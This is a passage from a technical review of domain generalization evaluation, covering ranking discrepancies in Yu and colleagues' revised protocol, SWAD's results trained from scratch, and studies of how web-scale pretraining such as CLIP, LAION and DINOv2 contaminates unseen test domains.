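- **SagNet on OfficeHome.** With MoCo-v2, SagNet scores 59.2% in the summary table but 61.2% in the detailed one. The four domain results average 61.2%. Using that figure would lift SagNet from 9th to 7th, push IRM and Fishr down one place each, and lower the correlation with scratch training from 0.576 to 0.503.
- **First place from scratch.** Yu and colleagues write that SWAD comes first, but in their detailed tables Mixup has the higher average, 46.65% against 46.4%. Their published correlations come out right only if Mixup is first. With SWAD first, they would be 0.309, 0.612 and 0.636.

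Neither changes the overall conclusion, but the second matters for which method wins without pretraining. SWAD does better than Mixup on DomainNet (37.5% to 34.5%) but worse on NICO++ (55.3% to 58.8%).

### SWAD's reversal

In the first version, SWAD had no advantage over ERM when trained from scratch. Yu and colleagues concluded that SWAD and Fishr "seem to fail to work without pretraining", and suggested that progress under DomainBed had come from better use of the pretrained weights. In the CVPR version, however, SWAD did have an advantage over ERM when trained from scratch.

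| Accuracy from scratch (%) | ERM, first version | SWAD, first version | ERM, CVPR version | SWAD, CVPR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 36.3 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| NICO++ | 53.7 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 55.3 |

Under the revised protocol, SWAD leads ERM by 4.2 points on DomainNet and 6.2 on NICO++. Most of the change comes from ERM's scores, which fell by 3.0 and 4.6 points, while SWAD's rose by 1.2 and 1.7. On DomainNet, holding out a second domain leaves less training data, which could explain part of ERM's drop. That doesn't explain the drop on NICO++, where the original protocol already held out two domains at a time.

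Yu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal in the CVPR text. It undermines the first version's most striking claim. It also makes the scratch ranking a doubtful reference for the others, since changing the training procedure can apparently move a leading method by several points relative to ERM. Mixup outperformed ERM more consistently on NICO++, by 4.0 points in the first version and 9.7 in the second.

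SWAD's method raises a further question about what its success means. It starts averaging at step $t_s$, when the loss on held-out data from the training domains stops falling, and ends at step $t_e$, when that loss has clearly begun to rise:

$$\theta_{\text{SWAD}}=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

$\theta_t$ is the set of all the network's weights after step $t$. The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Cha and colleagues argue that such solutions generalize better to new domains.

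Cha and colleagues acknowledge that SWAD makes little use of domain information. It uses domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain into every training batch. In their tests on PACS, SWAD raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.7% on the training domains and from 85.3% to 87.1% on unseen domains.

SWAD, the most consistent winner under the revised protocol, improves training in general rather than learning from the differences between domains. It can also be combined with methods that do use those differences. Adding SWAD to CORAL raised CORAL's average on five datasets from 64.5% to 67.3%, slightly above the 66.9% for SWAD with ERM, so ranking SWAD and CORAL as competitors is somewhat misleading.

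### Adoption

The clearest later use of the protocol is a partial one by Cui's own group. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for predicting how well a trained model will do on unlabelled data from a new distribution. It holds out groups of domains on DomainNet and NICO++, as the protocol recommends, and includes models that start from MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 weights. But it also includes models that start from supervised ImageNet weights or from the weights of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. This is reasonable because the benchmark is meant to cover many kinds of model, not to rank training algorithms.

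The group also writes that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM, citing DomainBed as part of the evidence. This claim is hard to reconcile with SWAD's 3.3-point lead in the group's own CVPR results with MoCo-v2.

The revised protocol does not seem to have replaced DomainBed's outside the group. For example, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* still follow the older practice.

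## Does the objection apply to models pretrained on web-scale data?

ImageNet's 1.3 million training images include few drawings or paintings, so sketches are fairly new to a network pretrained on ImageNet, but not to CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images in many styles. In the first version of their critique, Yu and colleagues asked what counts as distribution shift when a model has been pretrained. They dropped the question from the CVPR version, but it matters more as pretraining datasets grow.

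### What counts as a shift?

The definition of domain generalization compares the test distribution $P_{te}$ only with the training domains. Pretraining adds another distribution, $P_{pre}$. If a researcher fine-tunes CLIP on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then sketches are new relative to those training domains, but $P_{pre}$ already includes them.

*Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how pretrained models learn, argues that it is enough to study subpopulation shift, where the pretraining data already include every kind of test data but in different proportions. One reason it gives is that people usually fine-tune a pretrained model on the new distribution. But domain generalization is about cases where they can't, such as a hospital that has no labelled scans from a new machine.

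In the CVPR version, Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest available pretrained weights to anyone who wants the highest accuracy on a new domain. Their advice on pretraining applies only to comparing how well methods generalize from training domains to test domains. They add that domain generalization remains an important problem because even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V lose accuracy under distribution shift, and because fields such as medicine often cannot collect enough varied data.

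This position is reasonable, but following it requires some way to tell how much the pretraining data reveal about the test domain.

### Copies of test images and images in the same style

The simplest check is to search the pretraining data for the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared seven popular image datasets and found identical or nearly identical images in both training and test data, at rates of up to 10%. Every benchmark examined had some images in the pretraining datasets.

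Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish sample contamination, where the pretraining data contain the test images or near-copies of them, from domain contamination, where the data contain other images in the style of the test domain. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and others removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well on sketches and paintings. However, at least 6.4% of the images left in that training set were renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, clipart and other images with simplified textures.

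The 2024 experiment removed the whole style. It used LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, of which about 200 million remained after deduplication.

1. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from ImageNet and DomainNet test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural, or as renditions, were correct.
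3. They ran the classifiers on all of LAION, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
4. They trained CLIP from scratch on the natural images, and trained other copies on equally large datasets that included renditions.
5. They tested each model on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, from which they had removed images that did not belong to the intended domain.

| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
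|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions closed the gap and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the pretraining data directly and kept the network and the number of images the same. The relative loss of accuracy on renditions was also similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

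Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", which is a little too strong. An accuracy of 17.81% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and they found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helped the models recognize renditions, but much less than training on renditions did.

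The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing drawings from the effect of seeing them with captions, which often name the object. The distinction matters for the advice to prefer self-supervised weights. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on the same data were about equally robust whether they learned from labels, from captions, or from unlabelled images followed by fine-tuning. If so, removing the labels does little to address domain contamination.

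They also found that several standard test sets mix styles. At least 5% of the images in DomainNet's clipart, painting, infograph and real domains are of the opposite type, including some photographs in clipart and painting. Even a network trained from scratch on those domains has therefore seen photographs before it is tested on "real".

### Splitting the test data

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) respond directly to Yu and colleagues' advice. They keep CLIP because it is the more realistic case, and divide the test images by how well CLIP had already learned to match each image to its label.

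CLIP has one network that turns an image $I$ into a list of numbers $f_I(I)$ and another that does the same for a text $T$. It can classify images without further training by choosing the label whose text is most similar to the image. Teterwak and colleagues measured the similarity between each image and its correct label, such as "A photo of a dog", before any fine-tuning:

$$\text{AlignmentScore}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

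They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many were mislabelled, and images above 0.4, because these often contained the label as written text. They then split the rest at 0.21. The table gives averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

| Method | Well-matched images (%) | Poorly matched images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
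| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood and MIRO both keep the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, and MPA, like SWAD, averages weights during training. SWAD, which won under the revised protocol, beats ERM here too, but it scores 1.9 points lower than MPA alone on the poorly matched images. Teterwak and colleagues suspect that SWAD overfits to the training domains because it uses validation data from those domains to decide when to average.

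Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP already knows and fail to learn new features that generalize. CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly matched images than on the well-matched ones. But the model that was also trained on the test domain drops by 15.2 points, so much of CLIPood's drop may occur because the poorly matched images are harder. Teterwak and colleagues found that the labelled object tends to be smaller in these images, for instance a car in front of a large historic building. They also placed the dividing line between the groups where accuracy began to rise, which makes a contrast more likely.

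The comparison with unmodified CLIP also complicates their conclusion. CLIPood outperforms CLIP by 9.0 points on the poorly matched images and by 5.7 on the well-matched ones. Some of the larger gain is expected, because the researchers selected those images for CLIP's low scores, which left more room to improve. Still, the training domains evidently helped with images that CLIP had not learned well. Plain ERM did not have this benefit, and it lost 7.9 points on the well-matched images.

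### Does similarity to the pretraining images matter?

Teterwak and colleagues also measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in LAION. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, while the match between image and label predicted it well.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, found something similar after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on 33 other datasets. A measure of how much the images differed from ImageNet barely correlated with performance (−0.10). A measure of how much the categories differed correlated at −0.61, and the average of the two measures at −0.76.

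These results fit poorly with the argument from FID, where visual distance from ImageNet largely tracked the advantage of linear probing. They don't refute it, because FID compares whole domains, and Yu and colleagues used it to predict the difference between two training methods, not accuracy itself. Nearest-neighbour similarity may also be a poor measure in a collection as large as LAION, where most test images probably have a fairly close neighbour. The filtering experiment shows that having the test style in pretraining can matter a lot, even if similarity scores for single images don't capture it.

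Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a domain. They trained it until a classifier could no longer distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on quickdraw doodles.

The forgetting was only partial. CLIP still recognized nearly half of the sketches, so it is not equivalent to a model that has never seen DomainNet. The forgetting also affected other data. CLIP's average on the 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, while continued training on the ordinary images alone would have lowered it only to 49.7%.

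### Self-supervised models trained on web-scale data

Yu and colleagues recommended self-supervised weights based on results with MoCo and SimCLR, both pretrained on ImageNet. Newer self-supervised models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from far larger image collections, also without labels or captions. By Yu and colleagues' criterion, if probing beats fine-tuning with these models, self-supervised weights can leak information about the test data too.

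No published study appears to have made this comparison for DINOv2 or DINOv3 on the DomainBed datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports the nearest result. A linear classifier on features from a large DINOv3 model averaged 95.4% on PACS and scored at least 92.3% in each of the four styles. That average is about ten points above the one Yu and colleagues reported for a fine-tuned supervised ResNet-50.

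The DINOv3 network is much larger, and its score doesn't satisfy their criterion without a fine-tuning result. But only the last layer was trained on PACS, so the pretrained features must already have separated the PACS categories well in every style. Pretraining without labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a PACS score measures what a model learned from the training domains.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed:

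- In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), replacing weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with DINOv2 weights generally improved linear probing and made full fine-tuning significantly worse.
- *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) reports a 13.76% higher success rate with a frozen DINOv2 than with one that continued to train.
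- In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), DINOv3 weights were about as good as ImageNet weights when frozen, but only the DINOv3 weights improved clearly with full fine-tuning. This was a test of ordinary transfer to a new task, not of generalization to an unseen domain.

Results are more consistent for CLIP and similar models, where full fine-tuning tends to help most on datasets the original model handles poorly. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that fine-tuning methods generally left CLIP less accurate than it was originally on shifted versions of ImageNet, but full fine-tuning often raised accuracy by more than 20 points on camera-trap photographs of wildlife from new locations. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) reports a similar split on DomainBed. Methods that train small added modules do slightly better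 where CLIP is already accurate, while full fine-tuning does much better on hard datasets such as TerraIncognita.

This pattern fits Yu and colleagues' idea that preserving pretrained features helps most when pretraining already covered the test data. It also shows that some tests remain difficult after web-scale pretraining. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), a frozen SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text, had an F1 score of 11.3 out of 100 at new camera-trap locations. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with how often its predictions are right. Adapting the model without category labels raised the score to 21.4.

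*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) found a similar weakness in DINOv2. Its average F1 score with a linear classifier fell from 0.721 within a dataset to 0.451 when the test images came from another dataset. The average for ordinary convolutional networks fell only slightly further, from 0.719 to 0.436, so DINOv2's much broader pretraining did little to reduce the drop.

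### Test data newer than the model

Researchers can rule out sample contamination by testing on data created after a model's release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this for models that forecast time series such as electricity use or web traffic. They compared six pretrained models with seven other methods on data from January 2026 onwards, after all six had been released.

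The pretrained models won in five of seven groups of data. Their largest advantage over the best classical method, a 28% lower error, was on weekly counts of Wikipedia page views. Wikipedia page views also made up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the model families. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series, TimesFM models placed on average 0.53 ranks better than Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 ranks better on everything else.

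Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series cannot explain the difference. But the effect is modest, and TimesFM may be better at Wikipedia traffic for some other reason. The study is still a useful warning about the method, because a new test set can contain no copies of the pretraining data and yet come from a domain that the pretraining data covered.

### Comparing the strategies

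| Strategy | What it can show | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict pretraining to self-supervised ImageNet weights, or use none | How training methods compare when the starting weights contain less about the test domain | Uses weaker models than people use in practice, and ImageNet's photographs remain |
| Filter the pretraining data | How much a model's accuracy depends on having seen a style | Requires hand labelling and new pretraining, and a style that a classifier can recognize |
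| Make a pretrained model forget a domain | How fine-tuning methods perform when the model knows less about that domain | Forgetting is incomplete and damages other knowledge |
| Split the test data by how well pretraining matched image to label | Which images account for a method's gains | Cheap, but confuses unfamiliar images with hard ones and needs a new split for each pretrained model |

Filtering gives the clearest answer about pretraining because it changes only the data. But each training run by Mayilvahanan and colleagues took several days on four or eight A100 processors, which a well-funded laboratory can afford but not everyone who wants to test an algorithm can. Their strict classifier also accepted fewer than half of the natural images, so filtering requires a very large starting collection.

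Yu and colleagues want to compare domain generalization algorithms, which this experiment did not do. The two approaches could be combined, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues planned to release the CLIP models they trained. Researchers could take the model trained only on natural images, fine-tune it on several photographic domains with different algorithms, and test each resulting model on drawings. They could not use DomainNet in the usual way, since holding out only sketches would leave clipart and paintings in the training data.

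Splitting the test data takes the fewest resources, but it does not yet work for models such as DINOv2, which lack the text network needed to compute the alignment score. Teterwak and colleagues leave these models to future work.

Cui's group has since put more emphasis on predicting where existing models will fail. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues argue that this is worth doing as well as developing new training algorithms. Prediction avoids having to decide whether a domain is truly unseen, because a user mainly needs to know how accurate the model will be there. They tested ten prediction methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked well on artificially corrupted images, such as blurred ones, but generally failed on natural shifts.
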